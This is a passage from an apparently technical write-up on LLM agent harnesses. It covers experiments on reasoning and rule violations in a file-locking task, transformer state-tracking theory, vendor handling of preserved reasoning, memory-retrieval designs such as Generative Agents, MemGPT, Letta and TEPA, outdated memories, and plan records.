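Keeping the model's earlier replies in the prompt also helped when the model didn't reason before the current command. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions per model and had the model choose a command directly, with or without those replies. Keeping the full replies cut violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B, partly because both models attempted fewer moves.

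Deleting old reasoning from the prompt can make a model mostly stop reasoning. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B the history as plain text instead of chat messages, and kept only the commands, it wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in 87% of turns, compared with 13% when its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. The model probably imitated the bare commands in its transcript, much as earlier mistakes led to more mistakes in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues. The violation rate was 17.7% with only the commands and 7.6% with everything kept.

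### What goes wrong without reasoning

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations involving log files. In 106 of them, it tried to move a file that the transcript explicitly gave as locked and that had not been toggled since. Failure to keep track of the toggles therefore explains few of the violations. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore think that reasoning both combines events into a current state and connects that state to the rule about what the agent may do.

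The researchers asked Qwen3-8B directly whether a file was locked and measured how well its answers separated locked files from unlocked ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without reasoning, it scored 0.99 for files that no job had toggled since the transcript last gave their value. For files toggled an odd number of times since then, it scored 0.28, worse than guessing, because its answers tended to follow the outdated value. Reasoning raised that score to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on the toggled files with or without reasoning, although reasoning made its actions much safer.

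### Why intermediate text helps a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers before producing each token. A longer history gives every layer more text to process but doesn't add layers, so the network can't do more operations one after another. Tracking a state may take one such operation per event. If the model writes an intermediate result, that result becomes input for the next token and passes through all the layers again.

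Theorists often describe state tracking with a finite automaton, a machine that has a limited number of states and moves between them as events arrive. A lock is an automaton with two states, and *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) gives a two-state problem like this as one of the simplest examples. A harder problem is to follow five objects through a series of rearrangements, as in a shell game with five cups. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can do this for sequences of any length only if it writes intermediate steps. The proof assumes that a class of problems called TC⁰ is smaller than another called NC¹, which is a standard but unproven assumption.

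TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when their gates can count. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without intermediate text in this class. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that transformers can simulate any finite automaton if the number of intermediate steps grows in proportion to the input length. The gain is much smaller if the number of steps grows only logarithmically. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any limit of r(n) ≥ n steps on an input of length n, raising the limit to r(n)^(1+ε), for any ε > 0, makes some new problems solvable.

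The theorems don't predict that a model will fail after three toggles. They concern inputs of unlimited length, and circuits in TC⁰ can tell whether a number of toggles is odd. Le and colleagues mention a proof that fixed-depth transformers can't do this, but it relies on a simplified version of attention. The theorems also describe what some choice of weights could compute, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find those weights. Qwen3-8B's wrong answers show only that this model hasn't learned to update a lock reliably without writing anything down.

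### Notes that go out of date

A later event can make a note in the transcript wrong, even though it was correct when the model wrote it. The toner agent would have this problem if the supplier cancelled order 812 after the agent had noted that it was open. To test the effect, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 decisions per model in which an earlier visible reply correctly described a log file as unlocked. They compared two versions of each prompt. In one, nothing later happened to the file, so moving it was right. In the other, the newest message announced a toggle, so the file was now locked and moving it broke the rule. The table shows in how many cases the agent moved the file.

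| Reasoning before the command | Notes kept | Qwen3-8B, no toggle | Qwen3-8B, after toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, no toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, after toggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Yes | No | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| Yes | Yes | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

For Qwen3-8B without current reasoning, keeping the notes raised the number of unsafe moves from 10 to 31. The lower count isn't evidence that the agent without notes took the toggle into account, because it moved the file in 10 cases with or without the toggle. The notes made the agent move the file more often, and the toggle then reduced the number of moves only from 36 to 31. The notes did not increase unsafe moves for Qwen3.5-9B, which made 20 without them and 17 with them.

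In another 75 cases per model, the note correctly recorded the file as locked, and the lock was not toggled afterward. When the models did not reason at the current step, keeping the notes reduced unsafe moves from 19 to 3 for Qwen3-8B and from 10 to 0 for Qwen3.5-9B.

Reasoning made both models respond to the toggle, but Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases when it had both reasoning and notes. In all 21, a job had toggled the same file earlier in the episode, and the model wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. In 11 of these cases, it wrote that the job had toggled the file "again". The model seems to have had trouble telling the new announcement from the old one.

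A small change to the harness helped with this. The researchers numbered the announcements ("Event after command 4") and added a sentence explaining that each was a separate event. In a new run of both versions, the change cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 26 to 13 of 75. It had no clear effect when the model didn't reason, and little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely made this mistake.

### An accurate state table

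A program can compute the locks exactly, so the obvious fix is to put the answer in the prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi tried this on 400 saved prompts per model. They compared a correct table of every file's lock and location with the model's own reasoning. They also compared it with two kinds of text that shouldn't contain the answer, a row of dots as long as the reasoning and reasoning from a different episode.

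| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B violation rate | Qwen3.5-9B violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 40% |
| Dots | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| Correct state table | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The table helped much less than the model's own reasoning. When asked about the locks, both models read the table almost perfectly, but they often moved files it listed as locked. With the table, Qwen3-8B also checked files far less often (18 times instead of 155) and moved them more often (148 instead of 79). Its total violations therefore rose from 21 to 32, although the rate per attempt fell. A later experiment with project plans shows that agents can ignore accurate checklists too.

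The harness inserted the table after an empty reasoning block, so the model had to give a command without writing anything about what the table implied. The experiment shows that a table can't replace reasoning, but it didn't test the two together. That combination may well be better than either alone. In RefactorBench, an accurate summary of the edits helped an agent that wrote out its thoughts before acting.

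The researchers also tested whether a model's reasoning determined its action. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 of them, even though the file was locked according to the history in the same prompt. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs with the swapped reasoning.

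Changing only the words "locked" and "unlocked" inside the reasoning had almost no effect on the moves. After one such edit, the text included "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone. The models seem to follow the plan the reasoning reaches more than the facts it lists. If so, an error in the plan is dangerous even when the rest of the prompt is correct.

### How far the results reach

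These are two small models from one developer, working on one toy task. Reasoning lowered the violation rate at every size of Qwen3 tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but by 11.5 points for the largest and 20.5 for the 8-billion version. The reduction may be smaller still for leading models. In the note experiment, the researchers added most of the toggles to saved prompts, including the toggles behind all 21 errors described above. The full history was also always available, and keeping the reasoning may matter more for an agent whose harness has shortened or deleted its old observations.

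Developers using the strongest commercial models can no longer choose the condition that did worst, because they can't turn reasoning off. OpenAI rejects requests to do so for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the models with the same restriction. The model may still skip reasoning when a request looks simple, and developers still have some control over what happens to the reasoning afterwards.

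### What interfaces do with old reasoning

With an open model, whether earlier reasoning stays in the prompt depends largely on the chat template, the code that turns a list of messages into the text the model receives. The templates for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning by default, so Mouseli and Moayedi had to copy it into the conversation as ordinary text to keep it.

Whether an agent keeps its earlier reasoning also depends on where one turn ends and the next begins. In the locking experiment, every observation arrived as a new user message, so the default template dropped the reasoning after every command. Anthropic treats a series of tool calls as a single turn and requires developers to send the reasoning back with each tool result. Even with Anthropic's older models, an agent working alone for an hour therefore keeps all of its reasoning. Fireworks AI, which hosts open models,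 gives developers similar instructions for agents that reason between tool calls.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't let developers read the raw reasoning of their models, and offer summaries instead. Harnesses that store the history themselves, as Codex does, therefore need to return text that they aren't allowed to see. Both companies solve this problem with encryption. When OpenAI isn't storing the conversation, each reasoning item in a response includes an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The harness saves the item and sends it back in its original place, and the server makes the reasoning available to the model again.

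OpenAI has a setting that controls whether the model receives this reasoning from the current turn only or also receives whatever is available from earlier turns. Models before GPT-5.6 receive only the current turn's reasoning by default, while GPT-5.6 also receives the earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also lists the feature for GPT-6. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends keeping reasoning from all turns when the task's goals, assumptions and priorities stay the same. That fits the locking results, where notes were most useful while the facts behind them hadn't changed.

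Anthropic states that keeping old reasoning doesn't harm a model's performance. Mouseli and Moayedi's results are broadly consistent with this for agents that also reason at each step. When the models reasoned before the command, outdated notes barely changed how many unsafe moves Qwen3-8B made (19 without notes and 21 with them), and Qwen3.5-9B did much better with notes than without.

Encrypted reasoning also limits how a harness can edit the rest of the prompt. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on recent models, each block of reasoning is tied to everything before it. If the harness changes the instructions, the tool definitions or an earlier message, the request may fail or the model may have to continue without the later reasoning. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI removes reasoning if the harness inserts or rewrites text ahead of it, but lets the harness delete whole items. A harness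 that keeps a state summary near the top of the prompt and rewrites it at every step would therefore keep losing the model's reasoning. Adding the new state at the end avoids this and preserves the prompt cache.

Switching models can have the same effect. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can't read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so it answers without that reasoning. If the harness has kept the encrypted blocks, Fable 5.1 can use them again when the conversation switches back to it.

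Developers can't correct reasoning they can't read. If someone deletes a password from the history, Anthropic advises deleting all the reasoning after the point where the password first appeared, because the encrypted text may also contain the password. Outdated notes and outdated facts in an agent's long-term memory are a similar problem. The developer can't change "unlocked" to "locked" inside an encrypted block, and can only discard the reasoning or add the new fact further down.

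## Generative Agents and MemGPT: retrieving memories into the prompt

The agents described so far carried their history, or at least the recent part of it, in the prompt. An agent that runs for months can't do that, because its record outgrows the context window and most of the record is irrelevant to the current step. The usual solution is memory retrieval, in which the harness keeps the record in a store outside the prompt and copies in only a few items. The agent's performance then depends on choosing the right ones. In Generative Agents (2023), the harness picks the memories before each call, whereas in MemGPT (2023), the model looks for them by calling tools.

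### Generative Agents: the harness picks the memories

*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien et al., 2023) describes a simulated town of 25 characters, all run on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The characters get up, go to work and talk to each other, and a user can interview them. Without a memory, they would have the same problem as the toner agent. When the prompt contained only a character's background and the time of day, a student named Klaus had lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1 p.m.

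Each character has a memory stream, a list to which the harness adds a sentence for everything the character does or perceives. Next to the sentence it keeps the time it created the entry and the time it last retrieved it. Before a call, the harness scores every entry against a query describing the current situation. It then puts the highest-scoring entries into the prompt, as many as fit. The score has three terms:

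score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the memory. It falls to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week.

When the harness creates an entry, the model rates its importance as a whole number from 1 to 10. The rating prompt gives brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a breakup as an example of a 10.

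Relevance measures how close a memory is in meaning to the query. A model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and a value near 1 means the texts are about much the same thing.

The three terms have different ranges, so the harness rescales each one with (x − min)/(max − min). On each term, the memory with the lowest value gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

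Suppose it is Thursday, the toner agent's store holds three memories, and the query is "order toner from the second supplier". The rescaled values are in brackets.

| Memory | Last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager approved the second supplier | 2 days ago | 0.79 (0.78) | 5 (0.80) | 0.70 (0.83) | 2.42 |
| The second supplier does not deliver on Fridays | 30 days ago | 0.03 (0) | 6 (1) | 0.80 (1) | 2.00 |
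| The receptionist watered the plants | 1 hour ago | 0.995 (1) | 1 (0) | 0.20 (0) | 1.00 |

The agent gets both useful memories if the prompt has room for two. With room for only one, the prompt leaves out the note about Fridays, and the agent may promise the office a delivery that won't come.

Retrieving a memory makes it count as recent again. If the harness had retrieved the Friday note yesterday, the note would have scored 2.48 and come first. The manager's approval would have dropped to 1.63, although nothing about it had changed, because the rescaling compares each memory with the others. This matters less with hundreds of memories. Because retrieval renews recency, a memory that the agent uses often stays near the top. This is useful for a standing fact, but an outdated address also keeps a high recency score if the agent looks it up every day.

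The harness adds retrieved memories to the prompt as a short summary. When a character called John sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the harness runs two queries, one about how John and Eddy are related and one about what Eddy is doing. The model summarises the results of both queries, and the harness puts the summary into a prompt with John's description, the time and the new observation. The model then suggests that John ask about the music Eddy is composing.

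The scheme has lasted well. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use it.

### Reflection

Answering some questions requires drawing a conclusion from many memories. When Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbor he saw often but only in passing.

Park and colleagues therefore had the harness add conclusions, which they call reflections, to the memory stream. The harness keeps a running sum of the importance scores of new events and begins generating reflections when the sum passes 150, roughly two or three times per game day. It sends the model the 100 latest memories and asks for three questions that can be answered from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about. It then retrieves memories for each question and asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the memories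 that support it. The harness stores the insights in the stream as new memories, with pointers to their evidence, and later reflections can build on them. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

Many current systems also have a model distil experience into lessons, which can lower performance even when the experience was good. In *Useful memories become faulty*, GPT-5.4 without memory solved every puzzle in a set from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. After it had turned correct solutions to the same puzzles into stored lessons, it solved 54%. On ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, scores rose over about the first 20 memory updates, then declined and eventually fell below the score without memory. Smallville's reflections were probably less risky because the harness added them to the observations without replacing anything.

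### What the ablation measured

After two game days, the researchers interviewed the characters with different kinds of memory switched off. One hundred people each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked five sets of answers by how believable they were. The researchers converted the ranks into ratings using TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of online games. A higher rating means winning more comparisons.

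| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| A crowd worker playing the character | 22.95 |
| No memories | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowd workers and the characters without memories. Each kind of memory therefore made the answers more believable. But every version with memories used the same retrieval score, so the experiment can't show whether recency and importance add anything to relevance, or whether equal weights are a good choice.

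Believable answers can also be false. Isabella, who works at a café, correctly recalled that her neighbor Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Another character said that a neighbor named Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*.

### MemGPT: the model manages its own memory

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows its design from operating systems. A computer can run programs that need more memory than it has because the operating system moves data between fast memory and disk. MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory and lets the model request that data be moved in or out. GPT-4's window at the time was 8,192 tokens.

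MemGPT's prompt has three parts. The system instructions, which the model can't change, describe the memory and its tools. The working context is a fixed-size block for key facts, such as the user's name and preferences, which the model edits through tool calls. The third part is a queue of recent messages, tool calls and results, and it starts with a summary of the messages that have already left the queue.

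MemGPT has two databases outside the prompt. Recall storage keeps every message, and archival storage holds any other text, such as documents or the model's own notes.

When the prompt reaches about 70% of the window (roughly 5,700 tokens for GPT-4), the harness adds a warning to the queue. The model can then save important information to the working context or to archival storage. If the prompt fills the window anyway, the harness removes messages that take up about half the window and has the model write a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The removed messages stay in recall storage.

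Suppose the toner agent runs on MemGPT, and in June someone in accounts asks why the bill for March was so high. The messages from March left the queue long ago. One retrieval could go like this:

1. The harness adds the question to the queue, saves a copy in recall storage and calls the model.
2. The summary at the head of the queue mentions toner orders but no prices. The model outputs a request to search recall storage for "March toner order", with a flag that asks for another call straight afterwards.
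3. The harness checks the request, runs the search and adds the first page of results to the end of the queue. It returns results in pages so that one search can't flood the prompt.
4. Because of the flag, the harness calls the model again at once. The first page contains only delivery notices, so the model asks for the second.
5. The second page includes the message in which the manager approved a more expensive supplier. The model answers the question and leaves out the flag, and the harness waits for the next event.

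This took three model calls, whereas Generative Agents would have run its search before the first call. But the model could continue searching when the first page wasn't useful.

The main experiment used a dataset of conversations between pairs of people, each with five sessions of about a dozen messages. A separate model wrote a question about those sessions, and another judged the answers. The ordinary models received a summary of the sessions, while MemGPT could search the full text.

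| Model | With a summary | With MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

The gains are large, but the comparison is weak. At Packer and colleagues' estimate of 50 tokens per message, all five sessions come to about 3,000 tokens, which GPT-4 could have read in full. The experiment shows that searching the original text works better than relying on a lossy summary, but not that it works better than reading everything, which is the comparison that matters when a conversation fits in the context window. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained least, perhaps because the design only works if the model searches well.

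### From memory blocks to files

MemGPT became Letta, a company whose software runs agents with long-term memory. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes the current form of the working context, which is a set of text blocks that the harness places at the start of every prompt. Each block has a label, a description of its purpose, a size limit and the text itself. The prompt includes all of these, along with how much of the limit the text uses, for instance 84 of 5,000 characters. Because the blocks are always in the prompt, the agent doesn't need to retrieve them.

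Several agents can share one block, so a change by one reaches all of them. Setting a block's text through Letta's interface replaces all of it, so if two programs do this at the same time, the later write erases the earlier one. Editing a block also makes prompt caching less effective, because it changes text near the beginning of the prompt.

In March 2026, Letta announced that it would remove MemGPT-style tools for editing memory in a database. Its agents now keep their memory as files in a git repository, which programmers use to track versions of their code. According to Letta's *MemFS*, a memory labelled "persona" becomes the file persona.md, which the agent reads and edits with ordinary file tools.

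Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a similar design, in which the model can use six commands to view, create, edit, insert into, delete and rename files in a directory called /memories. The developer's application carries out these commands and can keep the files on a disk, in a database or anywhere else.

In Anthropic's example, a user requests help with a customer's support ticket. The model first requests a directory listing, and the application returns the names and sizes of two files, customer_service_guidelines.xml and refund_policies.xml. The model opens the guidelines, which include addressing customers by their first names, but not the refund policies. It then offers to help write a response and requests the details of the ticket.

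It could hardly have searched for those guidelines without some sign that they existed. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this problem "memory blindness": an important fact sits in the store and nothing in the prompt points to it. Anthropic's interface deals with it bluntly. Whenever the memory tool is on, the interface adds an instruction in capital letters to view the memory directory before doing anything else. The same instruction tells the model to assume that its context could be reset at any moment, so it should write down its progress. (For long software projects Anthropic recommends a dedicated progress log.)

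### Keeping the path and searching on demand

A list of file names takes up little of the prompt, and the model can open a file when it needs the text. Anthropic calls this just-in-time retrieval. Coding agents depend on it because a software project may contain thousands of files, and a change involves only a few of them.

The search tools are old and simple. The ls command lists a directory, glob finds files whose names match a pattern, and grep finds lines containing given text. LangChain's *How agents can use filesystems for context engineering* notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, relies heavily on glob and grep. It adds that searching by meaning can work badly on code and technical references, because their text has little ordinary meaning for an embedding to capture. Grep also searches the files as they are now, whereas embeddings computed earlier may describe text that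 has since changed.

Searching for exact text fails when the wording differs. If the toner agent searches its notes for "supplier", it won't find a line that says only "vendor". A capable model can try the other word if it suspects there is something to find, but each attempt takes another call. Descriptive file names help, so whether a memory is found again depends partly on whoever wrote it, usually the model.

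Plain files have outperformed specialised memory tools in at least one direct comparison. In Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), an agent that could search conversation files scored 74.0% on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations between people. Letta ran the test itself and sells an agent harness, so it has an interest in the conclusion that specialised tools are unnecessary. Still, the result suggests that a more elaborate store is not always better.

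### Results on LongMemEval

LongMemEval (2024), one of the most widely used tests of long-term memory, has 500 questions about conversations between a user and an assistant. According to *DeferMem* (2026), the questions test five abilities: extracting a fact, combining several sessions, keeping up with changed information, reasoning about time, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. Chroma took the chat histories for its context-rot test from the smaller version of LongMemEval. The larger version has about 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens per question, more than Claude Fable 5.2's context window can hold.

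The best systems now score so high that the benchmark can no longer separate them by much. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) cites a score of 95% that Mastra, a company that makes software for building agents, reported for its own memory system in February 2026.

Some headline figures measure only retrieval, which is easier than answering questions. MemPalace, an open-source memory system, became known for a score of 96.6%. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) explains that this is the share of questions for which at least one of the five retrieved results came from a session containing the answer. If a question required combining information from three sessions, finding one of them would count as a success, even though the agent couldn't answer from that session alone.

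MemPalace's developers had also advertised 100% for another version, but they later withdrew that figure because they had reached the last 0.6% by inspecting and fixing particular wrong answers. On 450 questions that they hadn't used for tuning, the system retrieved a correct session for 98.4%.

A successor, *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), is about the memory of working agents instead of chat assistants.

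### Missing and irrelevant memories

Generative Agents describes two retrieval failures in its simulated town. Rajiv had heard that Sam was running for mayor, but told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the election too closely. Tom had one memory of hearing about Isabella's Valentine's Day party and another of planning to discuss the election there. The harness retrieved only the second, so Tom said he wasn't sure there was a party, but that he needed to talk to Isabella about the election there.

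Agents at work make the same mistake as Tom. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that when a task depended on several stored facts, tool-using agents acted on the ones worded most like the task. A request to "order toner" resembles notes about toner but not a note that the office is closed next week, which matters just as much. This is a reason to keep some information in every prompt, as Letta does with memory blocks and other harnesses do with a plan record.

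The opposite failure is retrieving something irrelevant. A search for the five most similar memories will return five even if none is useful, and Chroma's experiments showed that text resembling the answer does more harm than other text. The problem also gets worse as the store of memories grows. As the characters in Smallville learned about more places, some began going for lunch at the bar, which Park and colleagues had intended as a place for the evening.

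Retrieval can work correctly and still return a memory that is wrong. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the long-term stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86–100% appeared as confirmed information. OpenJarvis kept the limits on a proposal, for example that it applied only to one project, in just 4–11% of cases.

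A stronger model can write worse memories. In one test in *StaleBench* (2026), GLM-4.6 added facts from its own training to the memory store, including one about a cycling team that the source material never mentioned. That fact was true, but it dated from after the period in question. Answers based on GLM-4.6's memories were right 61% of the time, compared with 83% for answers based on a smaller model's memories.

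### When a stored fact changes

A changed fact is harder to handle than a missing one because the old memory still matches the query. If the toner agent's usual supplier moves, the old address is as relevant as the new one, so retrieval often returns both. *When Does Memory Help?* found that agents given both values averaged them, asked the user or picked the outdated one, since nothing in the prompt showed which was newer.

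*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed that outdated memories can be worse than none. In the main test, an agent had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, and its memory recorded which tool had worked for each kind of task. Partway through, the right tools changed without warning. The table gives the success rates after the change, averaged over 50 runs.

| Memory | Success after the reversal |
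|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Append-only: keep everything and retrieve from all of it | 0.210 |
| Last write wins: a new success replaces the old entry | 0.210 |
| Clear the whole memory after failures | 0.796 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

Append-only memory did well until the reversal and then kept recommending tools that no longer worked. Replacing old entries didn't help because that version stored only successes. The agent kept following its old memory and failing, so it rarely had a new success to store.

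TEPA repairs this by learning from the failures. It counts how often the evidence supports a memory (s) and how often it contradicts it (f), and estimates the chance that the memory still holds as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

It withdraws a memory when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or when the success rate over the most recent outcomes falls below 0.34, given at least three outcomes. A withdrawn memory moves to an archive, where people can inspect it but ordinary retrieval can't reach it. New evidence can then establish a replacement.

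The second rule probably causes most withdrawals, because a memory with ten successes would need 25 failures before q fell below 0.3. In Zhou and colleagues' checks, changing the threshold for q made little difference, while looking back over a longer stretch of recent outcomes slowed the recovery. When they switched off withdrawal, success after the reversal fell to 0.211.

The test used a fixed program instead of a language model to choose the tools, so that the results would depend only on the memory. But a fixed program follows a bad memory every time, while a language model might try another tool after one fails twice. Zhou and colleagues express the condition as ξη > b, where ξ is the chance that retrieval returns the outdated memory, η is the chance that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit of the memories that are still correct. With a language model η may well be lower, so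 0.210 is better read as a demonstration of what can happen than as a forecast. They repeated the test with real files and data-processing tools and got nearly the same numbers, but a fixed program again made the choices.

Another test used memories of user preferences. After a preference was reversed, append-only memory succeeded in 13.8% of cases, compared with 83.7% for no memory and 87.2% for TEPA's best version. Over the whole run, that version was statistically no better than no memory. Withdrawing bad memories had removed the harm they caused, but the remaining memories gave little benefit.

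In another of their tests, the new facts arrived as plain statements and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did answer the questions. TEPA and last-write-wins both scored 0.890, and append-only memory scored 0.583. So when someone announces the change, keeping only the latest value is enough. TEPA's extra bookkeeping helps when the agent has to infer the change from its own failures. TEPA scored only 0.040 on questions that required combining several facts, which shows that a store can be free of outdated facts and still be useless for a given question.

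Both methods need to recognise that two memories are about the same thing. Zhou and colleagues did this with fixed labels, such as the type of task or the subject of a fact. But everyday changes often make a memory wrong without mentioning its subject. If the office buys new printers, for example, the note on which cartridges to order becomes wrong. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later fact indirectly invalidates an earlier memory. The best model tested scored 55.2%.

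### Overwriting and its costs

An agent sometimes needs the old value of a fact that has changed. If the toner agent had overwritten the supplier's name, it couldn't tell accounts who sent the bill in March. In *PACMI* (2026), a system in which a model rewrote memories in place correctly answered 42% of questions about earlier states, while systems that kept the earlier entries correctly answered essentially all of them. Overwriting is simpler, though, and *When Does Memory Help?* recommends it for addresses, schedules and other details that people revise.

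Overwriting can also erase lessons. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that rewrote their memory at every step with agents that only added to it. When a website rejected an action, the rewritten memory still contained the error message two steps later in only 25.6% of runs, and five steps later in 0.8%. The rewriting agents then repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the agents that only added to their memory. The website had not changed in these cases, so the older information was still correct and worth keeping.

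A model that decides which stored facts to delete can delete the wrong ones. *StaleBench* tested a method that looks up the five stored facts closest to each new statement and asks a model to keep, rewrite or delete each one. The reader gave an outdated answer in only 1.3% of cases. But for 13.3% of the facts, the search returned neither the old nor the new version, because the model had deleted facts about people or things the new statement didn't concern.

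The more promising systems keep old values but hide them from ordinary searches, as TEPA does. *Memory of Memory* (Qin, 2026) exposes one current value for each fact and keeps the older values with a record of what replaced them. On questions about updated facts, this reduced outdated answers from 19.4% to 10.9%.

Deployed tools mostly leave the model or the developer to deal with outdated memories. The audit of personal agents found that Hermes still held the outdated value after 27–47% of revisions. Anthropic advises developers to delete memory files that haven't been accessed for a long time. This saves space, but it would keep a wrong address that the agent reads every morning and might delete a correct note about a yearly service contract. Letta's git repositories keep every earlier version of a file, so an agent that overwrites a fact can still recover it if it checks the file's history.

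### Whether memory can be a plug-in

Sarah Wooders, one of MemGPT's creators, argues in *Why Memory Isn't a Plugin*, which Letta published in April 2026, that memory should not be treated as a component that developers can add to an existing agent, although many companies sell it that way. She says managing the context is the harness's main job, so adding memory to a harness makes as little sense as adding driving to a car. The harness controls what is kept when the history becomes too long, how instruction files are loaded, what the model can see of the file system, and whether the agent may change its own instructions, and an outside component controls none of these. She accepts that search over past sessions can be a plug-in, but considers it a small part of memory and says it is hard to do it much better than grep does.

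The locking experiment offers some support for this. An accurate state table often failed to stop models that had no chance to reason about it, and a memory service could have supplied that same table without error.

In *Your agent harness owns context, not truth*, Hendrickson agrees with Wooders about managing context but denies that context is the whole problem. The results on changed facts support his view. When the question is whether the supplier has moved, even the best harness can only present what the store returns, true or not. TEPA withdraws a memory before any retrieval and does not depend on a particular harness.

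Letta's own move to files also weakens its position, because a folder of text files is about the easiest kind of memory to move from one harness to another. The company is still right that every harness will load and present a memory differently.

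## A project-plan experiment: showing, telling or enforcing which steps are done

Partway through a long task, an agent has to know which steps are finished and which remain. A search of a memory store can easily miss a step, so many harnesses keep a record of the plan in the prompt throughout the task. In the locking experiment, models often moved files that an accurate table listed as locked. They can ignore a plan record in the same way, because it is usually just plain text.

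### Plans kept as text

Claude Code's to-do list is a typical plan record. The model creates each item as pending, changes it to in progress when it starts the work, and marks it completed when it finishes. Originally, the model rewrote the whole list to change anything in it. Anthropic later added tools that change one item at a time and can record which items must wait for others.

Manus, a general-purpose agent, keeps its plan in a file called todo.md and rewrites the file as it completes steps. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) explains that a typical task takes about 50 tool calls, over which the model can drift from its goals. Rewriting the file, which Ji calls recitation, puts a fresh copy of the plan at the end of the prompt, where the model is more likely to use it. The post gives no measurements, but StateAct's results also suggest that repetition helps, since restating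 the goal before each action accounted for nearly all of its improvement on the household game.

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate record. A model called the Orchestrator directs other agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code. It first writes a task ledger of known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses, then a plan that assigns steps to agents. Before each action, it answers five questions: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do. If the team stalls more than twice, the Orchestrator revises the ledger and the plan, and all the agents clear their contexts. The plan is a hint that no agent has to follow exactly.

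Fourney and colleagues also tried a simpler Orchestrator that only chose which agent would act next. Performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and calculation. The simpler version lacked loop detection and explicit instructions to the agents as well as the ledgers, so the missing ledgers may explain only part of the drop. A later system, *Magentic-UI* (2025), keeps a similar progress ledger and asks the user to approve each new plan.

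Some recent models seem to manage without a written plan. Anthropic now turns on Claude Code's list tools by default only for its older models, up to Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and says that newer ones keep track of multi-step work without a list. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues more generally that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve.

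### The plan as a graph

None of these systems shows how much the plan record itself contributes. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measures this by keeping the task and model fixed and varying only how the record reaches the agent. The agent runs a procurement project with steps such as selecting a vendor, signing a contract and ordering equipment. The user asks for steps out of order and changes the plan partway through.

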